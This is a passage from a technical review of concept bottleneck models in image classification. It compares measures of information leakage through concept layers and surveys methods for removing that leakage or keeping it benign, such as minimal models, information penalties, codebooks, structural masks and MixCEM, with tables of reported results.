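| TabularToy, strongly correlated | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
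| dSprites, uncorrelated | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, correlated | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, uncorrelated | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes, correlated | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Birds (CUB) | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10K) | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL did better than the oracle impurity score on all eight datasets, and its correlation was statistically significant on each. The case for ICL is weaker, because the oracle impurity score did slightly better on three of the artificial datasets. All three scores did worse when the concepts were correlated.

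Even CTL, with a correlation of 0.49 on the skin lesions, explains only about a quarter of the variation between models. The values of λ ranged from 0.001 to 10 on the two real datasets, so part of the agreement may be due to weakly supervised models doing badly on both measures. The matched pairs are better evidence because the two models in each pair have the same ordinary scores. CTL and ICL together ranked all three pairs correctly.

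### Vectors, and models that bypass their concepts

Mutual information is hard to estimate for long vectors. Parisini and colleagues use a method based on the distance from each example to its three nearest neighbours, which works when examples lie close together. When a concept vector has 16 numbers, the examples are too far apart. Splitting each number's range in half gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 regions, but CUB has only 11,788 photographs.

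The error in estimating mutual information depends on the length of the vector. CTL subtracts the information in a one-number concept label from the information in the representation, so if the representation has 16 numbers, the two estimates have different errors and the subtraction is unreliable. For Concept Embedding Models, Parisini and colleagues therefore drop the label term and use the average of I(ĉᵢ; y)/H(y). This average is suitable for comparing models whose vectors have the same length, but it has no baseline value that indicates no leakage.

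Computing CTL from the model's concept probabilities is easy, but it doesn't measure leakage in the vectors, which the label predictor receives. As training put more weight on the concepts, leakage in the probabilities fell, while each concept's vector held more information about other concepts.

The task-leakage scores that Skirzyński and colleagues found on the robots, given earlier, are CTL scores and need similar caution. The Concept Embedding Model scored 0.098 and the scalar model 0.052, but this does not mean that vectors leak twice as much, because the layers hold different kinds of representation. ProbCBM's score of 0.108 is too close to 0.098 to rank the two vector models.

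The label predictor may also be unable to use information that a probe can find. A probe trained on the vectors of robots with foot shapes missing from the model's training set predicted whether those robots' feet were pointy with 99% accuracy. Probes trained on the familiar robots were only 30% to 90% accurate on the new ones. Like these probes, the label predictor had been trained only on familiar shapes.

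Alshami and colleagues measured concept use more directly by setting the most influential concepts to zero, one after another. They averaged the accuracy of the model's answers throughout, so a low average means that the model failed early. On CUB the average was 0.10 for the scalar model and 0.47 for the Concept Embedding Model, which suggests that each species is recognisable from many different vectors. The two tests are not quite equivalent, because a zero in a scalar layer means "absent", whereas a vector of zeros is an unfamiliar input.

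CTL can also be near zero when a model doesn't use its concept predictions to produce the answer. The Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Model learns an energy, a number that is low when an image, its concepts and an answer fit together. Until a user makes a correction, it predicts the answer from an encoding of the image, not from its concept predictions. Those predictions could match the labels perfectly, with no leakage to measure, and still have no effect on the answer. In this respect, the model resembles the network in the introduction that predicts concepts and species side by side.

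Interventions show this, because correcting concepts can make the energy-based model less accurate. On the robots, with single words chosen by CLIP as concepts, its accuracy fell from 85.4% without corrections to 70.7% after a perfect correction of at most one concept per robot. On CIFAR-100, Park found that its accuracy averaged 33.3% over the intervention curve, compared with 37.6% without corrections. A leakage score is therefore informative only if it describes the values the model uses to compute its answer.

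### Shuffled labels and purity

Park's shuffled-label test, described earlier, does not require estimating information. Each training image gets the complete concept list of another image, so the shuffling preserves how common each concept is and which concepts occur together. On CIFAR-100, the hard model stayed at chance (1%), but a stochastic model, which draws binary concepts from correlated logits, scored 5%. The leak is small, but it shows that a model can leak information even when it samples binary values.

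The test with shuffled concept labels is harsher on soft models than on hard ones. When the labels are shuffled, the best prediction for each concept is its overall frequency, and a threshold turns that into the same 0 or 1 for nearly every image. A hard layer then passes on almost no information. With real labels, its errors vary between images and could carry information that is absent when the labels are shuffled.

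Park therefore also compared each trained model's accuracy when using its own predicted concepts with its accuracy when given their true values. In a related CIFAR-10 experiment with random corrections, a hard model started at 86.8% accuracy and a label-free model at 86.7%. After 50 of the 143 concepts were set to their true values, the hard model's accuracy had risen to 89.3% and the label-free model's had fallen to 77.8%.

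Alshami and colleagues also introduced a purity score, which measures whether each true concept has one clear counterpart among the learned ones. For a true concept c and a learned concept ĉ, they compute the variation of information, the uncertainty about each that remains when the other is known, and turn it into an agreement between 0 and 1:

V = H(c | ĉ) + H(ĉ | c), A = 1/(1 + V).

Purity is the best agreement minus the second-best, averaged over the true concepts. Hard models had higher purity than soft models on all three datasets, and almost no leakage as measured by CTL.

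A layer that predicts every concept without error still has a purity below 1. If two concepts are independent and each is present in half the images, each concept's agreement with its own unit is 1. With the other unit, V is 2 bits and the agreement is 1/3, so the purity is 0.67. The purity falls to 0.36 if each concept is present in only 5% of images, and to 0 if the two always occur together. Purity is therefore hard to compare across datasets. Computing it for the true labels first gives the highest value that a faultless model could reach.

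V also puts soft models at a disadvantage because it counts every distinction within a learned value, useful or not. In the four-species example, the unit that separates the two black-winged species has V = 0.5 and an agreement of 0.67 with its own concept. A unit with the same amount of noise would score just as badly.

Alshami and colleagues add together purity, CTL and a measure of whether the model uses the right part of the image, and call the sum "intervention risk". I would keep the three separate because the image measure depends heavily on the method used to compute it. On the bird images, two of the three pairs of methods gave almost uncorrelated rankings of the six models (−0.03).

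### A short protocol

1. Compare each concept's accuracy with that of always answering "absent", and the model's answers with those of a predictor trained on true concepts.
2. Enter the model's own rounded concepts, then the true ones. Draw the intervention curve and compute the intervention score.
3. Compute CTL and ICL for each concept, using the values that the label predictor receives. If the true concepts leave the answer uncertain, add Makonnen and colleagues' measure for the whole layer.
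4. For vectors, compare only models with vectors of equal length, and test whether changing a vector changes the answer.
5. Run everything on a hard, independently trained model too, as a check on the scores themselves, and repeat the training several times.
6. If the results still conflict, retrain with shuffled labels.

CTL and the effect of corrections often conflict, and the explanation is often simple. If CTL is high but corrections help, the extra information is present, but the label predictor may hardly use it. In a vector model, the information may instead have survived the correction. If CTL is near zero but corrections hurt, the rounding test should come first. If rounding does no harm, the likely causes are labels that disagree with what the model learned, or unsuitable replacement values for logits. If rounding does harm, the information may be spread thinly over many concepts,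 which a measure for the whole layer can detect.

CTL and ICL can also rank two models in opposite orders. Parisini and colleagues say that one model leaks more than another only if both its scores are clearly higher, or if one is clearly higher and the other about equal. Otherwise, they do not rank the models. A builder who mainly cares what the final answer depends on should then give more weight to CTL, and one whose users will correct individual concepts should also look at ICL.

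Published results also conflict on whether giving the concept loss more weight reduces leakage. Parisini and colleagues found that it generally does in scalar models. Alshami and colleagues, also using CTL, saw this on PartImageNet but found almost no change on CUB. They tried weights from 0.001 to 1, while Parisini and colleagues went up to 10, so leakage on CUB may start to fall only at weights above 1. Different networks and training schedules could also explain the conflict.

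## Removing information that does not belong to a concept

Giving the concept loss more weight does not reliably reduce leakage, because that loss only measures whether a concept can be read from its unit. Almudévar and colleagues point out that a unit could encode the entire photograph and still have a low concept loss. Training needs a second requirement to keep other information out of the unit.

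Two terms from statistics describe the goal. A representation is sufficient if it keeps everything about its concept, and minimal if it contains nothing else. For a concept with true label C and representation Ĉ, minimal means

I(Ĉ; X | C) = 0,

so that once the label is known, the representation reveals nothing more about the image X. A unit that outputs 3 for every bird with black wings and −3 for every other bird meets both conditions. A unit that outputs 3 for one black-winged species and 6 for another is sufficient but not minimal.

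When the concept list is incomplete, a model that meets both conditions can be no more accurate than the true concepts allow. If a model scores far above that limit using only its concept layer, the layer is still leaking information.

### Predicting each unit from its label

The minimal concept bottleneck model of Almudévar and colleagues adds a predictor that runs in the opposite direction from the usual one, from a concept's true label to the value of its unit. If the label does not predict the value, the unit is carrying something else, and training penalises the difference. The total loss is

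L_y + λ Σᵢ L_c,ᵢ + γ Σᵢ (ĉᵢ − tᵢ)²,

where tᵢ is the predicted value of unit i and γ sets how strict the penalty is. The predictor can be a tiny network with about eight weights per concept. In the published training procedure it is simpler still, with tᵢ fixed at 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent.

One training step works as follows:

1. The encoder computes a number for each concept and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1.
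2. The label predictor computes the answer from the noisy numbers, which gives the task loss.
3. A small network for each concept predicts the concept from its own number, which gives the concept loss.
4. The penalty compares each number with 3 or −3, depending on the true label.
5. The weights of all the parts change to reduce the total.

The penalty needs the noise to prevent leakage. If the encoder separates the two black-winged species in the earlier example by a gap of d, centred on 3, the penalty is γd²/4. Without noise, the encoder could shrink the gap almost to nothing, and a label predictor with large weights could still tell the species apart. With noise, a small gap is hard to detect, and a gap of d can lower the task loss by at most d²/8. In this idealised case, leaking no longer reduces the total loss once γ is above 0.5, whereas no finite weight on the concept loss had that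 effect. Real networks needed a larger γ. On one dataset, some leakage remained at a γ of 3 and disappeared only at 5.

Almudévar and colleagues tested the method by leaving some factors out of the concept list. MPI3D contains pictures of an object that varies in shape, colour, size and position. The task was to name the shape, and they omitted the object's horizontal position from the concepts. In Shapes3D they omitted the colours of the floor and wall. They filtered both datasets so that the concepts and the omitted factors together determined the shape. For the photographs, they used only some of the available attributes as concepts.

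The first figure in each cell is the share of uncertainty about the omitted factors that the concept units remove beyond what the true concepts already remove. The second figure is the accuracy of the answers.

| Dataset | Soft | Hard, autoregressive | Minimal, low γ | Minimal, high γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% / 99.9% | 28.2% / 24.2% | 10.7% / 92.7% | 0.0% / 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% / 100.0% | 18.4% / 29.7% | 2.5% / 100.0% | 0.0% / 30.1% |
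| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% / 73.8% | 18.2% / 68.9% | 18.0% / 72.4% | 17.6% / 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% / 77.6% | 3.9% / 75.5% | 3.4% / 78.3% | 2.4% / 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% / 91.1% | 1.6% / 89.9% | 1.0% / 90.6% | 0.7% / 88.7% |

On the two artificial datasets, a high γ removed all the measured leakage, and accuracy fell to about the level of the hard model. With a low γ on Shapes3D, the units contained almost no information about the floor and wall, but the model still classified every shape correctly, so the units must have carried information about the shape itself. The leakage measure covers only the omitted factors, so it can miss leakage about the answer.

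The penalty also removed information irrelevant to the task. In Shapes3D, the soft model's units reduced uncertainty about the camera's orientation by 20.6%, and a Concept Embedding Model's vectors reduced it by 40.9%. In the minimal model, the reduction was zero at every γ.

On CIFAR-10 the penalty removed very little. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult on varied images and suggest that it depends on the encoder's capacity. Uncertainty about the concepts is a likely cause, since the models predicted only about 85% of them correctly. If 80% of the images that look a certain way have a concept, the value with the smallest average penalty is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−3) = 1.8. These in-between values vary from image to image, and the label predictor can use them much as it uses soft probabilities.

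The penalty covers everything in the image except the concept's own label, so it acts on both task leakage and inter-concept leakage. At the highest γ, concept accuracy on the bird images fell only from 96.3% to 95.8%.

Corrections are also simpler, because the user's "present" or "absent" becomes exactly 3 or −3. On CIFAR-10 and the birds, correcting several concepts could make the soft model worse. The minimal model with a low or medium γ gained the most from corrections, especially when only some concepts were corrected. On the animals, where no model leaked much, all the models responded about equally to corrections.

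The omitted factors are unknown in practice, so a builder can't choose γ by measuring them. Almudévar and colleagues suggest using the oracle impurity score, which ranked models in much the same order as those measurements did (rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.90). Each correlation comes from a small number of models, and the score is noisy, so it is safer to check the accuracy ceiling as well.

### Penalising information about the image

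Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalise all the information that the concept layer holds about the image, including information about the concepts themselves. Leaving out constants, the loss is

L_y + L_c + β I(X; Ĉ).

The first two terms reward the layer for holding useful information, and the third charges for every bit. To estimate the charge, the encoder gives each concept's logit a mean and a standard deviation, then draws a value from that normal distribution. The estimate is the average of

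log p(ĉ | x) − log p(ĉ),

which compares how likely the drawn value is for this image with how likely it is across a random batch of other images. If every image had the same distribution, the two terms would be equal and the estimate would be zero. Each training step computes the concept and task losses on one batch, uses a second batch for this estimate, and updates the weights on the sum.

A second version replaces the estimate with a formula based on entropies. At first it damaged the encoder, and bird species accuracy was only 60.8%. When Galliamov and colleagues stopped the entropy term from changing the encoder's main layers, accuracy rose to 72.6%, about the same as with the first version.

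The penalty does less to prevent task leakage than it appears to. If the encoder adds one bit about the species that the concepts lack, the task loss can fall by one bit while the penalty rises by only β. Galliamov and colleagues used a β of 0.5 and tried values from 0.1 to 0.9, so leaking that bit would still lower the total loss. The penalty mainly discourages details that help predict neither the concepts nor the answer.

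They added it to several kinds of model. The table gives results on the birds with and without the first version. Impurity is the oracle impurity score multiplied by 100, and lower is better. The concept embeddings come from a later variant of the Concept Embedding Model, designed to respond better to interventions.

| Model | Species accuracy | Impurity, all concepts | Impurity, most informative half removed |
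|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint | 70.8% → 72.6% | 4.7 → 2.0 | 16.3 → 13.2 |
| Hard, independent | 64.4% → 69.1% | 3.8 → 3.7 | 14.3 → 14.0 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 76.1% → 77.4% | 3.9 → 2.7 | 14.2 → 11.1 |
| Concept embeddings | 75.9% → 77.3% | 8.7 → 6.1 | 20.9 → 18.0 |

Accuracy rose while impurity fell, which was possible because the full list of bird concepts identifies the species. On aPY, a set of photographs in 32 classes, the soft model's accuracy rose from 79.7% to 86.0%. Results for the animals changed little. Removing half the concepts increased impurity far more than the penalty reduced it, so when the list is incomplete, the method reduces impurity but does not eliminate it.

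It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the penalty. In the soft joint model, the information between image and concepts increased, even though the method penalises it. Galliamov and colleagues argue that the ordinary model discards useful features and that theirs keeps them. But changing β from 0.1 to 0.9 hardly affected species accuracy, which ranged from 72.4% to 72.9%. The method also adds noise to the logits, and noise alone can make fine codes harder to read. Training with the noise and a β of zero would separate the two effects.

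The evidence on interventions is more encouraging. The penalised models improved steadily as experimenters corrected more groups of concepts, while the ordinary soft model got worse partway through. The penalty raised the soft model's accuracy on the bird dataset, averaged over the whole intervention curve, from 54.4% to 64.6%.

### Replacing vectors with entries from a codebook

Both penalties leave the encoder free to output any value and make some values expensive. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Benign Leakage in Static Concept Embedding Models* (2026) restricts the values themselves. It uses vector quantisation, in which a network computes a vector, finds the nearest entry in a learned list called a codebook, and passes on that entry instead:

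ĉ = e_k, where k minimises ‖v − e_k‖.

For example, suppose the entry for "black wings" is (2, 0) and the entry for its absence is (0, 1). If the encoder computes (2.1, 0.2) for one black-winged bird and (1.8, 0.4) for another, the label predictor receives (2, 0) both times. In an ordinary Concept Embedding Model, the label predictor could have used the difference between the two vectors to identify the species.

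Choosing the nearest codebook entry blocks the gradient, as a threshold does. Models with codebooks commonly use the straight-through method to pass the gradient through this step, and also move each entry towards the vectors assigned to it.

The paper describes the resulting vectors as leakage-resistant in theory and reports experiments that support this. The protection depends on how many entries each concept has. With two entries, a concept can pass on at most one bit, however long the vectors are, so the layer carries no more information than a hard layer. This limit removes both task leakage and inter-concept leakage that depends on exact values, but a wrong choice of entry can still carry information, as a wrong binary value can. With eight entries, a concept could pass on three bits.

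A correction selects the other entry, so nothing from the image's own vector remains. ProbCBM's anchors have the same effect, but only after a correction. Here, the label predictor receives fixed vectors from the start.

When the concept list is incomplete, the fixed vectors have the same performance ceiling as binary values. The paper acknowledges that predictions from concepts alone may be worse than predictions from the full image. Its complete model therefore adds a limited amount of image information back to the vectors, and the paper's reported results matching or surpassing leading models come from this version.

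### Limiting which concepts can influence an answer

The methods so far restrict what a unit can hold. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead restrict where its value can go. In their framework, CREAM, an expert draws a graph of which concepts may influence each other and which may influence each class. A table A then contains a 1 for every allowed connection and a 0 for every other. With a linear label predictor, the score for class j is

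bⱼ + Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ ĉᵢ,

so a forbidden concept has no effect on the class, whatever weight training would have given it. A similar table controls which parts of the hidden layer can reach each concept. For concepts that exclude each other, such as different tail colours, the model uses a softmax, which makes their probabilities add up to 1.

Training otherwise follows the usual joint method. A frozen image network supplies the hidden values, and the masked layers compute the concepts and then the answer. Training adjusts the masked layers to reduce the sum of the concept and answer losses.

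Kalampalikis and colleagues tested this on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of ten kinds of clothing and accessories. They used eight concepts, such as "clothes", "shoes" and "tops". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts are all tops, so the concepts don't distinguish them, and a linear predictor given the true concepts reached 60.0% accuracy. The table shows the results as they added restrictions.

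| Restrictions | Answers right | Concepts right |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary soft model) | 91.2% | 96.7% |
| Between concepts | 90.3% | 96.4% |
| Between concepts, with exclusive groups | 67.6% | 98.5% |
| From concepts to classes | 57.3% | 99.1% |
| All three | 57.1% | 99.1% |

Nearly all of the effect came from restricting which concepts connect to which classes. In the ordinary model, a slightly raised value for "shoes" could distinguish a T-shirt from a pullover. Once "shoes" has no connection to either class, the raised value can't help separate them, so the task loss no longer rewards it. Concept accuracy also improved, perhaps because the units no longer had to serve two purposes.

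An allowed connection could still carry a code, since the exact value of "tops" could separate T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. An accuracy of 57% suggests that this didn't happen to any useful extent here, but it might on another task. The study measures leakage as accuracy above the ceiling, which would also miss a leak that only made up for other errors. The restrictions between concepts target inter-concept leakage, but they allow any influence the expert has permitted.

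On the birds, CREAM reached 71.1% accuracy, compared with 73.8% for the ordinary soft model. It got 85.7% of concepts right, well below the 94.2% for a hard autoregressive model. CREAM took 2.4 times as long to train as the ordinary model, while the autoregressive model took 14 times as long. The bigger drawback is that CREAM relies on an expert's knowledge, because a missing connection prevents the model from using real evidence. Kalampalikis and colleagues suggest leaving uncertain parts of the graph fully connected, or estimating them from data.

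The graph reduces the work of correcting concepts. On FashionMNIST, only six of the eight concepts affect the answer directly, so a user can ignore the other two. In one version of the model, the user can instead correct "clothes", which updates "tops". As the experimenters corrected more concepts, the ordinary model's accuracy fell towards 60%. CREAM with an added side channel started at 92.4% accuracy and improved with corrections.

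### The plain alternative

Hard concepts with independent training need no penalty weight, codebook or graph, so methods that add any of these should have some advantage over them. On the artificial datasets, the strictest minimal model was within a percentage point of the hard autoregressive model. It did slightly better than that model on CIFAR-10 and slightly worse on the birds and animals. The minimal model has the advantages of letting a builder choose a milder γ and handling a concept with several values, such as a colour, without splitting it into yes-or-no questions.

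The impurity scores of Galliamov and colleagues are also mixed. The penalised soft model did better than the plain hard, independent model on the birds (2.0 against 3.8), but the plain model did better on the animals (2.0 against 2.6). These scores call for some caution, because two other models have exactly the same reported scores on the animals as on the birds. It is also unclear what the penalised "hard" models pass on, because the paper's implementation notes describe only non-binary values.

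The hard, independent model was less accurate than the soft joint model, by about six points on the birds and four on the animals. Espinosa Zarlenga varied the number of bird concepts and found that independently trained models lost more accuracy than others as the list became less complete. This loss is part of the case for keeping some leakage, but it is also what we should expect if removal succeeds.

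None of these methods guarantees that every correction helps. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) found in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that correcting only some concepts can make answers worse, and that incomplete concept lists were associated with more of this harm. They studied models with a side channel, but partial corrections can also cause harm in a hard layer. Suppose the answer is "yes" when at least one of two concepts is present, the true values are (0, 1) and the encoder predicts (1, 0). The model answers "yes", which is right by luck. Correcting only the first concept gives (0, 0) and changes the answer to "no", which is wrong, while correcting both gives the right answer again.

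The minimal model is worth trying if hard, independent training loses too much accuracy or if users will correct only a few concepts. Structural limits suit tasks where experts already know which concepts matter for which class, and can be combined with hard concepts.

| Method | What it removes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal model | Task and inter-concept leakage, but little when concepts are uncertain | A weight to tune; accuracy falls towards the ceiling of the true concepts |
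| Information penalty | Mainly details that help with neither concepts nor answer | Noisy logits and an extra estimate; little or no accuracy |
| Static codebook | Differences between images with the same entry | Accuracy above the ceiling, unless the model adds image information back |
| Structural limits | Leakage through forbidden connections | Expert knowledge; accuracy above the ceiling, unless there is a side channel |
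| Hard concepts, independent training | Leakage through exact values | Accuracy, especially with an incomplete list; information about uncertainty |

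## Keeping extra information while preserving human control

Most methods that remove leakage also lower accuracy towards the level that the true concepts alone allow. In a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that removing leakage is often not worth this loss of accuracy.

Concept labels are expensive, and a builder can't foresee every concept a task will need. Taking concepts from a language or image-text model does not solve the problem, because these "label-free" models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, although the gap was small for the method of Gong and colleagues. I(Y; X | C) measures how much information the image contains about the answer beyond what the concepts provide. If it is large, the builder must either let the model use more information than the concepts carry or give up on concept models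 for that task.

This conclusion assumes that people will not accept much lower accuracy in return for a more interpretable model, and Espinosa Zarlenga cites user studies that support the assumption. It seems more plausible for a bird-identification app than for a hospital, where a less accurate model could leave uncertain cases to a doctor.

### Two conditions for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localization. The definition splits each concept's representation Ĉᵢ into a part C̄ᵢ that a correction changes and a remainder Rᵢ that it does not change. R is all the remainders together, and the subscript −i means "every concept except i".

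- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders hold everything that the image reveals about the answer and the true concepts do not.
- Localization: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). The part that a correction changes adds as much information about the answer to the rest of the layer as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

Sufficiency here concerns the answer, whereas in the previous section it meant keeping everything about the concept.

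Suppose four equally common species combine black or pale wings with a red or yellow belly, and only "black wings" is labelled. Wing colour and belly colour each carry 1 bit of information about the species. If an unlabelled unit encodes belly colour, both conditions hold. If the unlabelled units encode the species itself, sufficiency still holds but localization fails, because the wing unit adds 0 bits instead of 1. A label predictor could then predict the species without using the wing unit, in which case correcting that unit would not change the prediction.

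Even when a model meets both conditions, corrections work only if the label predictor uses the concept units properly. Espinosa Zarlenga gives the example of hybrid models, which keep their concept units separate from a side channel of unlabelled units. These models may meet both conditions and still hardly respond to corrections.

### Training with every concept corrected

Espinosa Zarlenga therefore adds a term to the training loss:

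L_int = average of L_y(f(g(x | C := c)), y).

Here g(x | C := c) is the concept layer for image x with every concept set to its true value. In each training step, the encoder computes the concept layer and the label predictor uses it to predict the answer. The training code then enters the true concept values, leaves the remainders unchanged, and runs the label predictor again. It adds the loss from this second prediction, multiplied by a weight λ_int, to the usual task and concept losses. For a Concept Embedding Model, this made training only about 10% slower. RandInt, which enters true values for randomly chosen concepts during training, has a similar effect.

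Espinosa Zarlenga proves that minimising L_int leads to sufficiency under certain assumptions. The corrected layer must consist of exactly C and R, and the label predictor must be flexible enough to make the best use of them. The lowest average loss for a given encoder is then

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

The data determine H(Y | C), so the encoder can reduce the loss only by increasing I(Y; R | C), the information that sufficiency requires. In the four-species example, an unlabelled unit that records belly colour reduces the loss from 1 bit to 0.

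The proof assumes that corrections are localized in this way and does not show that the label predictor will use the concepts. Unlabelled units that recorded the species would also reduce the loss to 0. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that the label predictor will use the concepts because of simplicity bias, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to learn simple solutions. When L_int supplies the true wing value, a label predictor that uses it needs only the belly colour from the encoder. If it did not use that value, the encoder would have to represent the wings again elsewhere. The hypothesis is plausible, but recognising a species as a whole may be just as easy for a pretrained image network, so it needs testing.

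### The test with 22 bird concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga randomly chose 7 of the 28 groups of attributes in the bird dataset (CUB), which left 22 concepts. The main comparison was between an independently trained model with only these concepts and a hybrid model that added 500 unlabelled units. Both had linear label predictors. The last column shows how many of a species' five most heavily weighted inputs, on average, were also in the independent model's top five.

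| Model | Species accuracy | Concept ROC-AUC | Shared top-five inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 47.61% | 93.90% | 4.45 (between two training runs) |
| Hybrid, with L_int | 73.31% | 93.65% | 4.31 |
| Hybrid, without L_int | – | – | 2.01 |

The hybrid model with L_int was far more accurate, and it predicted the concepts about equally well. Its accuracy rose as the experimenters corrected concepts, and eventually passed that of the independent model with every concept corrected. Without L_int, corrections did not improve the hybrid model. This is strong evidence that a model can have a lot of leakage and still respond well to corrections.

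The shared weights are weaker evidence that the two models reach their predictions in the same way. A top-five list ignores the combined effect of the other inputs. If five concepts have weights of 2, 500 unlabelled units have weights of 0.1, and every input equals 1, the concepts contribute 10 to the score and the unlabelled units contribute 50. The values of the unlabelled units also have no fixed scale, so a small weight can multiply a large value. These units matter a great deal, since the accuracy figures imply that the hybrid model is right on at least a quarter of the photographs that the independent model gets wrong.

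Espinosa Zarlenga also reports a larger area under the intervention curve for the hybrid model and treats this as a sign that the model responds better to corrections. But the area depends partly on where the curve starts. A model that stayed at 73%, even though corrections would not improve it, would have a larger area than one that rose steadily from 48% to 80%.

The most direct test of the simplicity hypothesis used a network with no concept loss. Espinosa Zarlenga assigned 22 units in its second-to-last layer to the 22 concepts, but used the concept labels only in L_int, as the values entered in corrections. The units still learned to predict their concepts without being explicitly rewarded for it, with an average ROC-AUC of 80.79%, and corrections improved the answers. This is probably because L_int teaches the label predictor what each unit should mean, and the ordinary task loss then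 pushes the encoder to output values that fit.

The result supports the hypothesis, but 80.79% is well below the 93.65% of the hybrid model with a concept loss. As with other concept scores on CUB, part of the 80.79% may come from recognising species.

L_int helped on other datasets too, but only when corrections left the extra information in place. On the animal photographs with 9 of their 85 concepts, scalar models trained jointly with L_int started out more accurate than independent ones, then lost accuracy as the experimenters began correcting concepts. In a scalar model, a correction overwrites the number that holds the extra information. Another dataset, of scenes in 717 classes, has only about 20 images per class, so the unlabelled units could memorise the images. Espinosa Zarlenga randomly switched off 75% of these units during training to discourage this.

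### Measuring and updating a side channel

A side channel keeps the extra information apart from the concept units, which makes it possible to measure how much the answer depends on it. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) proposes the Sidechannel Independence Score, the share of inputs for which the answer stays the same when the side channel is removed. If the score from n independent test examples is an estimate of the true score, the probability that it is off by ε or more is at most

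2e^(−2nε²).

With 1,000 examples, the probability of an error of 5 percentage points or more is at most 1.3%. This guarantee applies to new examples only if they come from the same source as the test examples.

The score would usefully supplement the comparison of weights in the 22-concept test. If the hybrid model without its side channel were no more accurate than the independent model, its score could be at most 1 − (0.733 − 0.476), or about 74%. The side channel would then change the answer for at least a quarter of the photographs.

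An ordinary side channel stays the same when a user corrects a concept, so it may still push the prediction towards the wrong species. Marcou and colleagues address this by treating the concept logits and the side-channel values as draws from one joint normal distribution. The model learns how strongly they vary together, so a correction can also update the side channel. For example, if a concept's logit and a side-channel value each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5, raising the logit by 4 raises the expected side-channel value by 2.

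This works only if the side channel and the concepts are moderately correlated. If they are uncorrelated, correcting a concept leaves the side channel unchanged. If the correlation is too strong, the side channel mostly repeats the concepts and adds little information beyond them.

### Failures on changed data

In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found that extra information can prevent corrections from working when the input is unlike the training data. Corrections should be especially useful on such inputs. For example, a radiologist may still recognise bone spurs on a noisy X-ray that the model gets wrong.

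Researchers added random black and white specks to test images and corrected the concepts. With every concept corrected, a scalar model was as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, because the same corrected values replace the encoder's predictions in both cases. A Concept Embedding Model remained much less accurate on the noisy images, because the vector selected by a correction still depends on the image and so contains the effects of the noise. They call this leakage poisoning, and it also affects models with side channels.

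Their alternative, the Mixture of Concept Embeddings Model or MixCEM, builds each vector from a fixed part and a part that depends on the image:

c⁺ = c̄⁺ + (1 − H(p)) r⁺(x).

The vector c̄⁺ is the same for every image, and r⁺(x) holds details specific to image x. H(p) is the entropy of the concept's predicted probability p, which is 0 bits when the model is certain and 1 bit when p is 0.5. The model therefore uses fewer details from the image when it is unsure of the concept, as it tends to be on noisy images. The vector for an absent concept has the same form.

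For example, suppose the fixed vector for "black wings" is (2, 0) and the image's part is (0.5, 1). If p is 0.95, the entropy is 0.29 bits, so the model keeps 71% of the image's part and the result is (2.36, 0.71). If p is 0.6, it keeps 3% and the result is (2.01, 0.03), which is almost the fixed vector.

Training adds a loss for predicting the answer from only the fixed vectors that the true concept labels select. This loss resembles L_int but leaves no remainder in the layer. Training also drops some of the image-dependent parts at random, so that the label predictor learns to work without them. In use, the model averages its predictions over 50 such random selections. After training, the builder adjusts the concept probabilities to better reflect how often the model is right.

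The table gives the accuracy of the answers on unaltered images, without corrections.

| Model | Birds, all concepts | Birds, a quarter of them | Animals, all concepts | Animals, a tenth of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, joint | 71.0% | 56.5% | 87.5% | 76.3% |
| Hybrid | 73.7% | 72.1% | 88.2% | 89.4% |
| Concept Embedding Model | 76.7% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% |
| MixCEM | 76.5% | 74.5% | 89.9% | 88.7% |

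On ordinary data, MixCEM had nearly the same accuracy as the Concept Embedding Model, so the fixed vectors reduced accuracy very little. Noise still lowered MixCEM's accuracy a lot. When the models used a quarter of the bird concepts and 5% of pixels were corrupted, its accuracy before corrections was 29.7%, compared with 24.1% for the Concept Embedding Model. MixCEM's larger advantage came from corrections, which improved it much more than the other models that use extra information.

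Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also propose a minimum standard for corrections. After a user enters some true concept values, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that receives only those values. On noisy images, MixCEM usually met this standard, except on CIFAR-10 and over part of the range of corrections on face images, whose concept labels are unreliable. No other model that could make up for missing concepts did as well.

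They also used Koh and colleagues' altered bird dataset, in which each species appears against a different kind of background in testing than in training. With incomplete concepts, MixCEM was more accurate than the other leading models both before and after corrections. With complete concepts and no corrections, ProbCBM was more accurate than MixCEM. Both models have fixed vectors for each concept, which may make the background less likely to influence the answer.

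MixCEM's protection depends on the model's predictions being uncertain when the input has changed. But a model can make a wrong prediction with high confidence, for instance if every photograph from a new camera has a tint that the model associates with a concept. MixCEM would then keep most of the misleading details. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues note that corrections can't help if the image is so degraded that an expert can't recognise the concept either, and that MixCEM does not always regain its full accuracy on changed images when the set of concepts is incomplete.

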